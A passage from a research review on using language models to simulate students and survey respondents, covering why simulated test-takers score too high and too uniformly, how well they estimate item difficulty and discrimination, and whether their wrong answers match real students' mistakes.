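| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian did not lower the scores. By JSD, random answering resembles the pupils more than any of the six models does.

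That result depends heavily on the measure, because JSD ignores how far apart the score bands are. Take an invented class, a strong model that always scores in the top band, and a guesser:

| Score | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–95% | 95–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pupils | 10% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| Strong model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Guesser | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

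The pupils' average score is 67.75%, calculated from the midpoint of each band. The model's average is 29.75 points too high and the guesser's is 29.75 points too low. Although these errors are the same size, the model's JSD is 0.86 and the guesser's is 0.52. This is because the guesser shares two well-filled bands with the pupils, while the model shares only one, which is nearly empty.

The Wasserstein-1 distance avoids this problem. It lines up the two groups from lowest score to highest and averages the gaps between paired scores. In the invented class, the distance is 29.75 points for both. In the Norwegian data, guessing missed the pupils' average by 30.9 points and GPT-5.4 missed it by 28.7, so this measure would probably put GPT-5.4 slightly ahead.

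The guessers' spread is also of the wrong kind. A pupil in this study answered about 30 questions, and over 30 questions luck alone gives guessers' scores a standard deviation of roughly 9 points. Nobody in a class of guessers is more able than anybody else, but JSD treats the luck as if it were variety. (Guessing also matched the pupils' ranking of the questions better than any of the six models did. A likely reason is that lists of checkboxes are hard both for children and for guessers, while true-or-false questions are easier for both.)

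So the pilot is strong evidence of a level error of nearly 30 points, but weaker evidence about spread. Near the top of a test's score range, even large differences in ability produce only small differences in scores. On a question of difficulty 0, students with abilities of −1 and 1 have success rates of 27% and 73%. If both had 3.5 more units of ability, their rates would be 92% and 99%. Simulated students could therefore differ in ability as much as real ones and still get similar scores because the test is too easy for them.

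### Separating level from spread

Song and Hong used simulations to separate the two errors in their comparison of 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 invented people. The invented people matched the real adults in their mix of age, education, region and sex, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b generated all their answers. The 14 questions, seven on computers and seven on mobile devices, ask people to rate skills such as installing software unaided on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". "Ability" here therefore means self-rated skill.

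On the human scale, the simulated people's abilities were 2.42 units too high for computers and 0.85 units too high for mobile devices. Their standard deviations were 62% and 73% of the human ones, respectively.

To isolate the effect of a level error, Song and Hong generated answers from the statistical model they had fitted to the human data, without a language model. They first gave the artificial respondents the human mean and spread, then raised only the mean to the language model's level, and then also reduced the spread to the language model's.

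| | Computers: "not at all" | Computers: spread | Mobile devices: "not at all" | Mobile devices: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real adults | 21.5% | 1 | 13.7% | 1 |
| Statistical model, human mean and spread | 21.1% | 1 | 13.8% | 1 |
| Mean raised | 7.7% | 0.90 | 8.4% | 0.96 |
| Mean raised, spread reduced | 1.8% | 0.62 | 3.9% | 0.73 |
| Language model | 0.2% | 0.62 | 0.3% | 0.73 |

Raising the mean by itself reduces the measured spread by only 10% for computers and 4% for mobile devices. The language model's spread was reduced by 38% for computers and 27% for mobile devices, so most of its spread error is not a side effect of scoring too high.

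The last two rows show that the language model also underused the answer "not at all". Even artificial respondents with the same mean and spread as the model's chose it about ten times as often. Song and Hong found the same pattern when they added facts about internet use to the descriptions. For 25 invented people who had not been online in the past month, the model answered "not at all" to 17% of the computer questions and "not really" to 75%. Among real adults who had not been online, 78% of the answers were "not at all".

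Song and Hong treat the simulations as reference points, not as a causal breakdown. The simulations assume a bell curve that does not quite fit the survey data. It predicts that 8.9% of people would give the lowest answer to every computer question, but 14.2% of survey respondents did. The study also covers only one model and one questionnaire, which measures claimed skill rather than test performance.

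### Why simulators come out too able and too alike

The usual explanation for the level error is the competence paradox, in which a model trained to give correct answers has to play someone who doesn't know them. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses the term competence leakage for the model's own knowledge showing up in the role-play. An experiment in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) fits this explanation. Simulators with an assigned misconception corrected their answers about equally often whether the feedback addressed that misconception, addressed a different one, or said only that the answer was wrong. They seem to have solved the problem again whenever the feedback suggested an error.

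Leakage should only make simulated students too able, but *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found errors in both directions. In the study, Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, played students whose answers were on record. On a Brazilian school-leaving exam in science, real candidates averaged 39% and simulated ones about 82%. On primary-school maths questions from China, real third-graders averaged 83% and simulated ones only about 50%. Some of that shortfall may come from the scoring, which compared answers with a key and could have rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. But Qwen2.5-7B also scored far too low in the American tests, which suggests that models can answer wrongly when prompted to, though their error rates have little to do with those of the people they simulate.

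Stating the desired rate of correct answers does not reliably produce that rate. Balog and Bakken told two models that they were below-average readers who get about two out of three questions right, and the instruction had little effect on one of them.

In some studies, simulated students vary little in ability because the prompts don't specify different ability levels. All 1,198 simulated pupils in the Norwegian pilot received the same instructions and differed only in which texts they read. Nothing in the prompt could make one pupil a better reader than another, so the experiment had almost no chance of finding a realistic spread of ability. The same problem affects the baseline that Zhou and colleagues used to test cognitive diagnostic profiling, a method that gives each simulated student a list of skills. The baseline prompts included no such list and always asked for a typical student.

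Studies that gave each simulated person their own description provide better evidence. In one condition, Jiang and colleagues supplied each student's earlier results and a profile. On a set of British maths questions from Eedi, this put the students in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.70), but their scores still clustered around one value, so the differences between them were too small.

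Song and Hong's figures allow a rough estimate of how much spread their descriptions could have produced. Among the real adults, age, education, region and sex accounted for 56% of the variance in total scores on the computer questions, so a simulator that gave everyone the average score for their demographic group would reach 75% of the human standard deviation. The language model reached 64%. The variance between its demographic groups was only 43% of the human value, so it also understated differences that the descriptions did convey. Missing information therefore explains part of the lost spread, but the model also underused the information it had.

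Instruction tuning, a second stage of training that turns a program that continues text into an assistant that follows requests, may be partly responsible. *SimBench* (2025), a large benchmark of simulated human behaviour, reports that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where people are divided. A model that has learned to prefer the single most likely answer will represent a group badly unless its members mostly give that answer.

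Questionnaire studies mostly find the same loss of spread, even though their questions have no correct answers. In the Lithuanian workplace survey that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used, the answers within one simulated questionnaire had a standard deviation of 0.79, against 1.19 for real people. This is variation within a person, but variation between people shrinks too. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, report a partial exception. They measured how evenly answers to a six-item scale used its five options, on an index from 0 to 2.32. Real people scored 2.20 and a model without a persona scored 1.24, but when the model was given real people's answers to a personality questionnaire, it scored 2.01. However, individuals' simulated scores matched their real scores only weakly, with average correlations of 0.15 to 0.21 across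 many pairs of questionnaires.

### Do more capable models simulate worse?

Several of these studies conclude that more capable models are less accurate at simulating people. In the Norwegian pilot, the stronger OpenAI and Gemini models each scored further from the pupils than their weaker counterparts. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Benedetto and colleagues that scored how consistently a model's accuracy rose with the ability level specified in the prompt. GPT-3.5 scored 0.86 and the more capable GPT-4 scored 0.74. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports that models that are weaker at maths often simulate struggling students better.

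The Norwegian differences are small, though. GPT-5.4 was 1.6 points further from the pupils' average than GPT-4o-mini, and both were more than 27 points too high. The American data are mixed even within the LLaMA family. With a grade prompt, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 missed the average student by 44 percentile points across the six tests and the 8-billion version by 28, which is consistent with the claim. In the LLaMA 2 generation, the larger model missed by 17 points and the smaller by 21.

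In studies of opinions and choices, by contrast, larger models have generally simulated people better. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested 85 models that shared an architecture and training text but differed in the computing power used to train them. Models trained with more computing power better predicted people's survey answers, their choices in psychology experiments and their later answers in a long-running study. Computing power explained at least 85% of the variation in each case. Larger models did not get better at simulating human biases such as risk aversion. *SimBench* also found that fidelity rose steadily with model size, although the best model scored only 40.8 out of 100 and extra computation when answering did not help.

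These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Ziems and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to the answers people chose, and excluded instruction-tuned models because instruction tuning tends to narrow the range of answers. More knowledge about people can only help with that task. But a model simulating a ten-year-old on a reading test has to perform below its own reading ability, which grows with every new version.

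Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B a student's record and asked it to predict, in the third person, what that student would do next, rather than role-play the student. The average score came within two percentage points of the real one on all three sets of questions, including the two where role-play had missed by more than 30. The spread of scores was less accurate. On the Brazilian exam, the Wasserstein-1 distance was still 17 points, although the averages differed by only one. Capability by itself therefore does not prevent a model from matching the right ability level. The claim that strong models miss that level holds best when they are simply told to act as a student, and even then it rests on few comparisons.

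### What old test data leave open

Most of these studies compare finished models that differ in size, age, training text and tuning at once, so they can show that a model is too able but not which part of its training caused this. To find the cause, researchers would have to change one factor and hold the rest fixed, as Ziems and colleagues did with computing power.

The human scores are not pure measures of ability either. The Norwegian pupils had one 45-minute session to get through as many texts as they could. Some of their wrong answers will reflect tiredness or boredom, which Balog and Bakken acknowledge their simulators do not model. A simulator that matched the scores exactly might therefore represent a good reader who had stopped trying as a poor reader.

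The models may also have been trained on the questions. The American questions, their answers and the percentage of students who chose each option are all on a public website. A model that has memorized the answers will look more able than it would on a new test, and its persona will seem to have less effect. Memorizing the percentages could instead make the simulation look more realistic than it is, because a model could use them to get each question wrong about as often as real students do, which it could not do for questions that no students had tried. This second error would be more serious, since test developers want simulated students mainly for new questions.

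Memorisation probably doesn't fully explain the high scores. On a reading test, the passage is in the prompt, and a capable model can find the answer there. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether models had memorised the questions in a workplace survey. The models could recite at most 4.7% of the items, and how much they could recite was unrelated to how well they simulated the respondents. But a workplace survey has no answer key to memorise, so this result is weak evidence about exams. A stronger test would use questions written after a model's training ended, with human answers collected at the same time.

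## Item difficulty and discrimination estimated from simulated answers

Item calibration studies use old questions, whose properties are already known, to test how well simulated students would work for calibrating new ones. The simulated students answer the questions, and researchers score each answer as right or wrong and fit an IRT model to the scores. They then compare the resulting difficulty estimates, and occasionally the discrimination estimates, with those from real students' answers.

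The practical case for simulating answers is that field testing, which means trying out questions on real people, is expensive and slow. Liu and colleagues note that PISA, an international school test, needs 250 to 750 respondents per item in each country. According to *Take Out Your Calculators*, a pilot study costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. By comparison, Zhou and colleagues paid between 3 cents and 14 dollars per 100 simulated students, depending on the model. Field testing can also leak questions before they are used in a real exam, which Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, mention as a particular risk for high-stakes exams.

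### Pooling models and adding personas

In 2024, Liu and colleagues had six models answer 20 questions from one college algebra lesson, 150 times each. Ability varied less within each model than among real students, with standard deviations between 0.29 and 0.58, compared with 0.98 for the students. But average ability ranged from −1.81 for Llama 2 to 0.37 for Llama 3, so a mixture of models could cover a much wider range than any single model.

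To choose the mix of models, the researchers matched each of 50 real students with the most similar simulated answer sheet and noted which model had produced it. They then drew 100 simulated students in the same proportions. Pooling widened the range of ability, but the resulting difficulty ranking matched the students' no better than the ranking from GPT-3.5 alone (rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.87). The RMSE fell only from 1.90 to 1.78.

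Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with a sample of 50 real students. The students' answers gave a rank correlation of 0.89, similar to GPT-3.5's, but their RMSE was 0.55, less than a third of the model's. The comparison favors the students because they belonged to the larger group that supplied the benchmark.

He-Yueya and colleagues define psychometric alignment as the correlation between item difficulties estimated separately from simulated and real answers. They pooled the answers of ten open-weight models to 50 maths questions from Eedi and found only weak alignment. They then gave models personas based on the age, sex and free-school-meal status of real pupils. The best combinations of model and prompt reached a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for random answers and 0.93 for other groups of real pupils. Adding traits such as numerical proficiency and maths anxiety to the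 personas did not improve alignment.

Smaller models often did better in these trials. On the maths questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.58, the 70-billion version 0.44 and GPT-4 0.20. But on a test of which words toddlers can say, the larger Llama did better, reaching 0.61 compared with 0.40 for the smaller one.

Later researchers have mostly given their simulated students a stated proficiency level or set of skills. Zhou and colleagues gave each simulated student a list of mastered and unmastered skills, which raised one model's rank correlation from 0.24 to 0.86 and cut its RMSE from 6.31 to 1.30. They also cite SMART, a method that trains simulated students to answer at a stated ability level.

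### Simulated classrooms

*Take Out Your Calculators* describes the largest trial of this approach in school maths. The researchers had ten open-weight models simulate students in grades 4, 8 and 12 answering 631 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Each prompt gave the grade, the topic and one of the test's four official proficiency levels, with its definition. A simulated class of 300 had 75 students at the lowest level (Below Basic), 105 at Basic, 75 at Proficient and 45 at Advanced, roughly as in the real population.

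The table shows how closely the percentage of simulated students who got each question right correlated with the national percentage. The second column gives the model's accuracy when it simply tried to answer correctly.

| Model | Own accuracy | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 74% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 56% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
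| Gemma 3, 12B | 78% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 83% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 92% | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 92% | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Average of all ten | | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Average of three Gemma models | | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

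The main results, in the last row, use three models that the researchers picked because they had done best on these same questions, so new questions would probably give somewhat lower figures. Averaging all ten models avoids this selection and does nearly as well in grades 4 and 8.

These are correlations of percentages correct, because the published data include no IRT difficulties to compare with. The researchers did fit a Rasch model to the simulated answers and checked whether its difficulties separated the questions labelled easy from those labelled hard. The Gemma models scored between 0.77 and 0.90 on this check, where 0.5 is chance. Fitting a Rasch model cannot improve the ranking, because when every student answers every question, Rasch difficulties put the questions in the same order as the percentages correct.

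Larger classes raised the correlation, with diminishing returns. With the smaller Gemma 2 model, the grade 4 correlation rose from 0.62 with 50 students to 0.67 with 100 and 0.69 with 300. Giving the students names helped about as much as making the class six times larger. A class of 50 whose first names were drawn from four ethnic groups and both sexes reached correlations of 0.72 in grade 4, 0.66 in grade 8 and 0.74 in grade 12.

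It is unclear why names matter. The models may be reproducing stereotypes about who is good at maths. Some of the gain may also come simply from varying the prompt, since random student numbers, which carry no stereotype, raised the grade 4 correlation from 0.62 to 0.66. Giving every student the same name did not consistently raise the correlation. In grade 12 it was 0.48 when the name was Eun and 0.77 when it was Inaaya. Because the choice of a single name can change the correlation this much, differences of a few hundredths between naming schemes are hard to interpret.

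The researchers conclude that models with weaker maths often simulate students better. This is true across model families, since most Gemma models are worse at maths than the Qwen models and track student performance better. The pattern mostly doesn't hold within families, where the strongest Gemma 3 model beat the weakest by 0.07 to 0.15 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama beat the 8-billion one in every grade. Gemma's lead could have another cause, perhaps its training text or tuning. A developer choosing a simulator would do better to test several models on old questions than to pick one because it is weak at maths.

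Results also varied by topic. In grade 8, the Gemma models' rank correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.79 on measurement questions but from 0.35 to 0.64 on algebra. On 150 British maths questions from Eedi, the smaller Gemma 2 model had a correlation of only 0.31, slightly better than the 0.28 from a text model trained on real difficulties. The American results may therefore be near the best the method can do.

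### Answering questions and judging them

*Take Out Your Calculators* tested a more direct method than simulating a class, which was to ask models what percentage of students would answer each question correctly. Their estimates were nearly uncorrelated with the real percentages, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.15. GPT-4o did no better than the open-weight models, and the researchers took this as confirmation that capability was not the problem.

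Results from newer models weaken that conclusion. Xiong and colleagues studied 667 retired questions from the US medical licensing exam and 528 from the exam for physician assistants. Six models rated the difficulty of each question and also judged which of two questions would be harder for examinees. Each question appeared in at least 40 comparisons, which a statistical model combined into a single ranking. Thirteen models also answered the questions without personas, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to the correct option.

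| Rank correlation with human difficulty | Doctors' exam | Physician assistants' exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, direct rating | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 4 31B, direct rating | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 31B, comparing pairs | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Best answering model, right or wrong | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Best answering model, probability of correct option | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Gemma 3 27B also failed at direct estimates of the American maths questions, so that failure may have had more to do with which generation of models was used than with the approach. Probabilities work better than right-or-wrong scores because they distinguish a model that barely favours the correct option from one that is confident in it.

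Combining judgments, answers and simple features such as question length gave correlations of 0.45 and 0.49 on questions held back for testing. The answers added little to the pairwise judgments, and the gain could have been due to chance. A single rating from Claude Opus 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, did about as well as the combination. An exam board might still prefer the open-weight models, because it can run them on its own computers without sending secret questions to another company.

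A model asked to simulate a class may instead be judging how difficult the questions are. In *Exploring LLM Simulations for Pre-Operational Prediction of Reading Test Item Difficulty*, Coniam, Milanovic and Lampropoulou (2026) had GPT-4 fill in spreadsheets for 671 simulated candidates on a 30-item English reading test from LanguageCert, a testing company. They gave it the real candidates' mix of proficiency levels and a syllabus. The simulated candidates averaged 55% and the real ones 57%.

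Despite the close match in averages, the simulation provided almost no information about particular items on this test. The simulated percentages fall in four steps: 83 to 86% on items 1 to 6, 70 to 73% on items 7 to 12, 45 to 54% on items 13 to 19, and 31 to 37% on the rest. GPT-4's answers seem to reflect an assumption that tests get harder as they go along. Its percentages correlate with the real ones at 0.45, only slightly above the 0.42 given by an item's position alone. The RMSE is 19 percentage points, whereas assigning every item the real average would have given 17.

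### Why discrimination is harder to recover

Two questions can be equally hard and still differ greatly in their value to a test. Suppose a class divides into a weaker and a stronger half:

| | Weaker half correct | Stronger half correct | Whole class correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Question B | 55% | 65% | 60% |

Question A separates the two halves well, but question B hardly separates them. A simulator only has to get the last column right to estimate difficulty, and errors in the two halves can cancel out there. Estimating discrimination requires getting the gap between the halves right on each question. A persona prompt that lowers a weak student's chances by the same amount on every question would make all questions look equally discriminating.

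The gap is also harder to measure. For a given number of students, the difference between two half-classes has twice the standard error of the whole-class percentage. And if every simulated student is too able, they may all answer question A correctly.

Most of the studies above could not have detected such errors because they used the Rasch model, which assumes that every item discriminates equally. Liu, He-Yueya, Zhou and their colleagues all used this model, as did *Take Out Your Calculators*.

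Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, tested discrimination directly on 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams. They measured it as the correlation between getting a question right and the total test score. They first asked 42 models to predict this value, using four prompts for each model. The median rank correlation between predicted and human values was 0.01 when questions were compared only with others written for the same language level.

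They then had the models answer the questions and calculated discrimination from the answers, treating each pairing of model and prompt as one student. The rank correlation rose to 0.23, but the estimates had an RMSE of 0.27, worse than the 0.13 from giving every question the average human value.

Simulated proficiency contributed little to the 0.23 correlation. Telling the models to answer as high-proficiency instead of low-proficiency candidates raised their accuracy by only 0.56 percentage points on average, and only 8 of the 42 models scored in the right order across low, medium and high. The average correlation was −0.01 when Chen and colleagues used the four prompts of a single model as the class, and 0.21 when they used all 42 models with no persona. Most of the correlation came from a partial overlap between the questions that separate strong models from weak ones and the questions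 that separate strong readers from weak ones.

Chen and colleagues deliberately kept their proficiency prompts brief, so more detailed ones might do better. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, where the prompts defined each level, estimated ability rose from Below Basic to Advanced. That rise is necessary, but it doesn't show that the gap between levels is wide on the questions that separate stronger from weaker real students.

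### Screening drafts or replacing field tests

Many of these researchers recommend using simulation to screen questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that simulated students could narrow a large pool of questions before real students try the rest. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) compared ten models' difficulty estimates with official IRT values for 1,031 questions from Brazil's school-leaving exam. The best models ranked the questions moderately well but systematically underestimated their difficulty. Brant and colleagues describe such models as calibrated tools for screening questions, not authoritative sources on difficulty.

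On this view, ranking the items correctly is enough, because a developer can discard the hardest drafts without knowing exactly how hard they are. The strength of this argument depends on how closely simulated difficulties correlate with real ones. The table below gives rough values, assuming that both follow bell curves.

| Correlation | Random pairs put in the right order | Hardest fifth correctly identified | Real students needed to do as well |
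|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60% | 33% | 1 |
| 0.45 | 65% | 41% | 2 |
| 0.75 | 77% | 60% | 10 |
| 0.82 | 81% | 66% | 16 |

Chance would give 50% in the second column and 20% in the third. The figures in the last column apply if the percentage correct varies between items as much as it does on the LanguageCert test, where the standard deviation is 17 points.

A correlation of 0.75 is high enough to make screening maths questions worthwhile, because only about 8% of the questions flagged as the hardest fifth would be easier than the median. The medical correlations, at 0.45 to 0.49, support a less demanding use, such as deciding which drafts an editor should look at first, and the Eedi correlation of 0.31 supports very little.

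Weak discrimination is a reason to rewrite a question, and simulated answers can help reviewers find some of the weak questions. About 103 of the Cambridge questions discriminated poorly. If reviewers had checked the 159 questions ranked lowest using the simulated answers, they would have found 42 of these poor discriminators, twice as many as in a random selection, but missed the other 61.

Simulation cannot yet replace field testing. The last column of the table shows that its estimates are only about as accurate as those from 10 or 16 real students, which are a poor substitute for estimates from 250. In a similar comparison, He-Yueya and colleagues found that a model trained on real children's vocabulary records was equivalent to 10 to 20 children. Adding more simulated students doesn't close the gap, because most of the remaining error comes from questions being harder or easier for simulated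 students than for real ones.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a useful simulation must match absolute values as well as order. Operational tests depend on the absolute values. If questions are harder than the developer believes, a pass mark sets a different standard from the one intended, and an adaptive test, which picks each question to suit the person's estimated ability, will pick unsuitable ones. Correlation does not detect these errors.

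In *If AI struggles to simulate a struggling student*, Quesen (2026) had two models write answers to reading questions at set ability levels. One model cited evidence from the text in 70 to 100% of its answers at levels where students should show limited ability. Quesen infers that calibrating on such answers would make difficult open-ended questions look too easy, and judges that neither model is ready for operational use.

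A developer with a bank of old questions can reduce the absolute error by simulating answers to those questions, comparing their simulated and real difficulty, and applying the resulting correction to new questions. This removes a constant shift or a stretched scale, but not the scatter. With a correlation of 0.75 between simulated and real difficulty, the typical error is still two-thirds of what it would be if every question were assigned the average difficulty. Xiong and colleagues fitted such a correction on 466 of the doctors' exam questions and tested it on another 201. Their lowest RMSE was 0.278, against 0.311 for predicting the average. None of these results would justify setting a pass mark without testing real candidates.

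Simulated answers could still improve the estimates from a small field test, depending on how they are combined with the real ones. Xiong and colleagues cite work from 1988 showing that outside information about items can stabilize IRT estimates when few people have answered. When Liu and colleagues pooled 50 simulated students with 50 real ones, the rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, but the RMSE also rose, from 0.55 to 0.71, because the simulated students were less able and shifted the whole scale. Using the simulated difficulties as initial estimates, corrected for level and then updated with real answers, would avoid that shift.

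## Whether simulated wrong answers match human ones

A simulated class can miss each question as often as real students do and still make different mistakes. This matters to a tutor because two students who both miss 325 − 74 may need different help.

### Equal scores, different lessons

Suppose a test offers four answers to 325 − 74. The right one is 251. A student who takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column gets 351, a student who adds instead of subtracting gets 399, and a student who borrows properly but miscounts 12 − 7 as 4 gets 241. Three classes have the same score on the question:

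| | 251 (right) | 351 | 399 | 241 | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 40% | 48% | 6% | 6% | A lesson on borrowing |
| Class B | 40% | 6% | 48% | 6% | Practice in reading the sign |
| Class C | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | A review of the basics |

If class A is real and class B is its simulated replacement, a developer using class B would end up with a tutor that is good at pointing out minus signs.

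Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, measure how scattered a class's wrong answers are by their entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the class that chose a given distractor, and the sum runs over the distractors. They compare H with the value it would have if the same number of wrong answers were spread evenly across all the distractors, which is 1.39 in this example. H is 1.39 for class C and 1.00 for both class A and class B. A low value suggests a shared misconception that a teacher can address. On a standard mechanics test, Diener and colleagues found that where wrong answers were most concentrated, most of them were the option that earlier interviews had linked to a known misconception. But entropy cannot distinguish class A from class B, so a simulator has to match the share of students who choose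 each distractor.

### Which wrong option

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* compared 18 open-weight models with real test takers on 1,053 four-option questions. The National Assessment of Educational Progress supplied 549 questions on reading, US history and economics, and the other 504 came from Cambridge English reading exams. The models' task was to answer correctly, with no persona. For each option, the researchers averaged each model's probability over four orderings of the options and compared it with the share of people who chose that option. Large models put nearly all their probability on one option, so the researchers flattened the probabilities by the amount that best fitted the human data.

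Even with this help, only a few very large models beat a simple baseline, and only on the easiest Cambridge questions. The baseline gives every question the same chance of a right answer and divides the rest equally among the distractors. The researchers conclude that models are bad at predicting which distractors people will choose. Their evidence is indirect, because the score they used (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another) also penalises a model for misjudging how many people will answer correctly. A model could therefore partly predict which distractors people will choose and still score worse than the baseline.

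Comparisons of the distractors alone find some agreement. Chen and colleagues used 502 of the Cambridge questions and found that a distractor's popularity among their 42 models correlated at 0.315 with its popularity among real candidates. They also measured whether a distractor drew mainly weak or mainly strong candidates, but the correlation for this was only 0.086.

The simulated maths classes in *Take Out Your Calculators* did poorly on a related test, which checked whether the most popular wrong option in the simulated class was also the most popular wrong option among real students. The paper reports a match on about 31 to 47% of questions, depending on the model. It puts chance at 25% for questions with four options and 20% for questions with five, but those figures wrongly include the right answer among the possible picks. A random pick among the wrong options would match 33% of the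 time with four options and 25% with five.

The percentages reported for each grade and topic also imply a narrower range. Combined over all 631 questions, they put all ten models between 34% and 38%. This is at most 13 percentage points above chance, and only one to five points above if nearly all the questions had four options. So even the models that ranked questions well by difficulty could predict roughly how many students would miss a question without reliably predicting which wrong answer those students would choose.

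Asking a model directly which wrong answer students choose most often gives similar results. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), the best model was right 65% of the time with two distractors and 50% with three, compared with 50% and 33% by chance. With four distractors, only one model reached chance.

Models match students' wrong answers more closely when they make mistakes of their own. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, gave models of various sizes 3,202 four-option questions in six subject areas, again without personas. When a model got a question wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49 to 59% of the time and their least common 12 to 19% of the time. Small models made far more mistakes than large ones, but the mistakes of both resembled students' mistakes to about the same degree.

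A rate of 59% may be as good as a real student's. In an example that Liu and colleagues use to explain their scoring, 30% of students choose one distractor, 20% another and 15% the last. A student who gets that question wrong has a 46% chance of having chosen the most common distractor (30 out of 65). The standard for the simulated maths classes is different, because the most common wrong answers in two large groups of real students should nearly always match. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but they raise the possibility that a model's wrong answers are more like those of real students when it is trying to answer correctly than when it is simulating a student.

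### Slips, misconceptions and deliberate errors

A student who answers 351 may have slipped or may believe in a false rule. A model has a further possibility: it may have worked out 251 and then picked something else because the prompt asked for a weak student. A single answer cannot distinguish these cases, but more evidence often can:

| | The same question again | A new question of the same type | Written working |
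|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Usually right | Usually right | A sound method with one faulty step |
| Misconception | Wrong in the same way | The wrong answer that the false rule predicts | The false rule from the start |
| Deliberate error | Hard to predict | Right, or wrong in a new way | Often the right solution, then an unexplained change |

Repetition is the most useful evidence that a student has a misconception and isn't just slipping. A student who slips on one question in ten will miss three in a row about once in a thousand times. A student who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will miss every question that needs borrowing, and anyone who knows the rule can predict each answer. Yuan and colleagues require a simulated student's misconception to appear wherever it is relevant, stay the same across equivalent questions, and leave the student competent elsewhere. A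 simulated student who follows this subtraction rule should therefore get 325 − 14 right, because no column needs borrowing.

The distractor studies above compared answers one question at a time, so they did not test whether the same simulated student made the same mistake twice.

Written working is less reliable evidence, because a model's explanation may not match its answer. One question in *Take Out Your Calculators* asked which of four expressions does not equal 2 × 5 × 8. In its explanation, a Llama model playing a student at the lowest level put the product at 40 and argued for one of the wrong options, but it then gave the letter of the right one.

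### Several routes to one wrong answer

Students can also reach the same wrong answer for different reasons. One student gets 351 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Another gets 351 by borrowing correctly in the tens column (12 − 7 = 5) but forgetting to reduce the hundreds. The first student doesn't understand borrowing, while the second has nearly mastered it. Their answers match only because 7 − 2 is also 5. On 325 − 84, the first student would get 361 and the second 341, so one more question is enough to tell them apart.

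Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write up to 12 explanations for each wrong answer to a word problem, in the voice of a confident seventh-grader who had made a single mistake. A second model judged whether each explanation was typical of that age. A third model, a small one with extra training in continuing flawed reasoning, received the explanation without its last line and tried to finish it. The explanation passed if the model reached the intended wrong answer.

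Of the 26,584 explanations, 67% received the top mark for realism, but only 43% led to the intended answer. So even believable explanations often failed to produce the error they were meant to explain. After Ikram and colleagues removed the failures and duplicates, 1,848 problems remained, and 53% of them had at least two distinct routes to the same wrong answer.

Another 24% of the explanations received the lowest mark. The judge's instructions reserved it mainly for incoherent arithmetic and for what Ikram and colleagues call "correct-then-fudge", in which the model solves the problem and then adds a step to make the answer wrong. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. Claude correctly worked out that the package held 10, then subtracted 6 for no good reason to reach the required answer of 4. A child could more naturally get 4 by subtracting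 both the 5 and the 3 from 12.

Models also struggled to continue from an existing mistake. When prompted to continue a flawed solution and preserve its errors, Claude Opus 4.6 still reached the correct answer about 70% of the time. The less capable gpt-oss-20b reached the intended wrong answer in up to 62% of cases.

These figures are weak evidence of how often real students take each route, because models wrote and judged the explanations. The wrong answers, too, came from a data set in which GPT-3.5 simulated the students.

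### Mistakes in Java programs

Programming exercises have no list of distractors, so a simulator has to invent the whole mistake. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, asked five models to write programs that would compile but contained exactly one logical error of the kind a beginner might make. The researchers compared these with 74,080 distinct faulty programs that university students in an introductory course had submitted for the same 37 exercises.

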